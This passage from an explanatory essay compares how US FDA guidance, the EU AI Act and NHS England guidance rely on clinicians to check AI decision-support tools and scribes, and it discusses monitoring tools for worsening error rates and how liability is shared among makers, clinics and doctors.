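The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool may recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital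 stays and past antibiotics. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

Some risk scores can now avoid FDA enforcement too. A tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but one that predicts them for the next 24 hours can't. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) add in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that makers can now describe their methods in less detail. The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the fourth, which ties it more closely to the clinician's ability to review the advice.

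The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent. Their concern is fair for risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The case against single recommendations is weaker, because in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors followed wrong advice more often when they saw five diagnoses than when they saw one.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

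Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many AI medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. Makers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

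These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing stresses that they will apply in addition to existing device law. Medical device makers had lobbied against this, and their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), complained that industrial AI received an exemption but medical devices did not.

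Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since a training course didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice.

England has more specific guidance on AI scribes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in March 2026, tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve any output before anyone acts on it. Organisations should train staff in their continuing responsibility to correct drafts. They should also audit clinical notes, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS organisations may still be liable for claims involving AI, so NHS England advises them to set out each supplier's liability in the contract.

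The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, has also published guidance on scribes. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, scribes intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are medical devices. The US is less strict in at least one case. The FDA won't enforce device rules on software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it.

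An AI scribe's intended use does not always match what it does, since some scribes add unintended diagnoses. NHS England warns that products built on LLMs may introduce new functions unintentionally.

### Will a clinician who can review the output do so?

All three sets of rules depend on a clinician checking the AI, but they differ in how far they make sure it happens.

| Rule | What it requires or recommends | Must anyone measure whether clinicians check? |
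|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device rules | The maker intends the software to let clinicians review the basis of its advice | No, though the FDA says some makers may need to run usability tests |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The maker designs the system so that people can oversee and override it | Not under this article |
| NHS England's guidance on scribes | The organisation makes sure users review and approve the output | Partly, because audits should look for errors in the notes |

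The US and EU rules concern what clinicians are able to do, but doctors who can review advice don't always do so. Earlier experiments and audits found doctors accepting planted errors, skimming reports in seconds and leaving drafts unedited. Even a willing doctor needs time, something to check the advice against and enough knowledge to see what is wrong with it. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes checking the output for each needs an extra 40 minutes. The clinic decides whether to provide that time, but the doctor may take the blame for missed errors if it doesn't.

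The best argument for keeping the doctor as the check on the AI's output is that only the doctor has the patient in front of them. The doctor can ask when the cough began, feel the abdomen or learn that the patient stopped taking a tablet last week. The AI's data may include none of this. An audit might find a mistake the doctor could have caught, but a month later, which is too late for that patient. Even an imperfect check stops some of the AI's errors from reaching patients.

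But a doctor's check of AI output is most likely to fail when patients need it most, because a doctor who is rushed or unfamiliar with a disease is also less able to spot a mistake. The check can also cause harm, since doctors sometimes reject good advice. In addition, one doctor can't easily notice that a tool has got worse. Suppose a doctor uses a tool with 100 patients a week, and an update raises its rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%. Even a doctor who recognised every error would see only about two a week instead of one. At the old rate, two or more errors would occur by chance in about one week in four, so a single week with two errors would be weak evidence that the tool had got worse.

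A clinic group that reviewed 1,000 visits would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. At the old rate, 20 or more errors would occur in only about one in 300 reviews of that size, so monitoring on that scale could detect a change that individual doctors would miss. Such a change is a realistic risk because the LLM inside a tool may belong to another company, which can update it. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked how manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions should divide the work of monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The paper sets no new requirements.

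Clinics can also audit what doctors do with the advice, as in the Nairobi trial, where physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. An audit of overrides alone would find under-use but miss over-reliance, and might teach doctors that following the AI is the safe choice, so reviewers also need to sample accepted advice. A log showing that a doctor closed an alert after two seconds could help the clinic improve the alert, but a patient's lawyer could also use it as evidence.

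A clinic could turn off suggested diagnoses in its scribe, or restrict a tool to the kinds of patients researchers have tested it on. Such limits don't depend on a doctor noticing each error. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes this approach in its nonbinding October 2026 framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that clinics should define what the AI may do and how much oversight it needs, then revise both as evidence accumulates.

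On 9 November 2026, AMA delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, as reported in NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also holds that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. Other provider groups have argued in comments to the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

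These groups represent the people who would otherwise pay, but their argument has merit. The maker is better placed than a GP to know how often its tool fails. Protecting doctors who decline AI advice would remove one reason to follow a suggestion they believe is wrong. Protection without exceptions, though, would also cover a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without reading it.

The AMA's October framework is more balanced. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Suppose an AI scribe turns "it might be the lisinopril" into a firm diagnosis. The scribe's maker could have tested how often its drafts remove doubt, the clinic could have audited signed notes and allowed time for corrections, and the doctor could have restored "might". Under this principle, all three could share responsibility for the delay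 in treating the woman's asthma.
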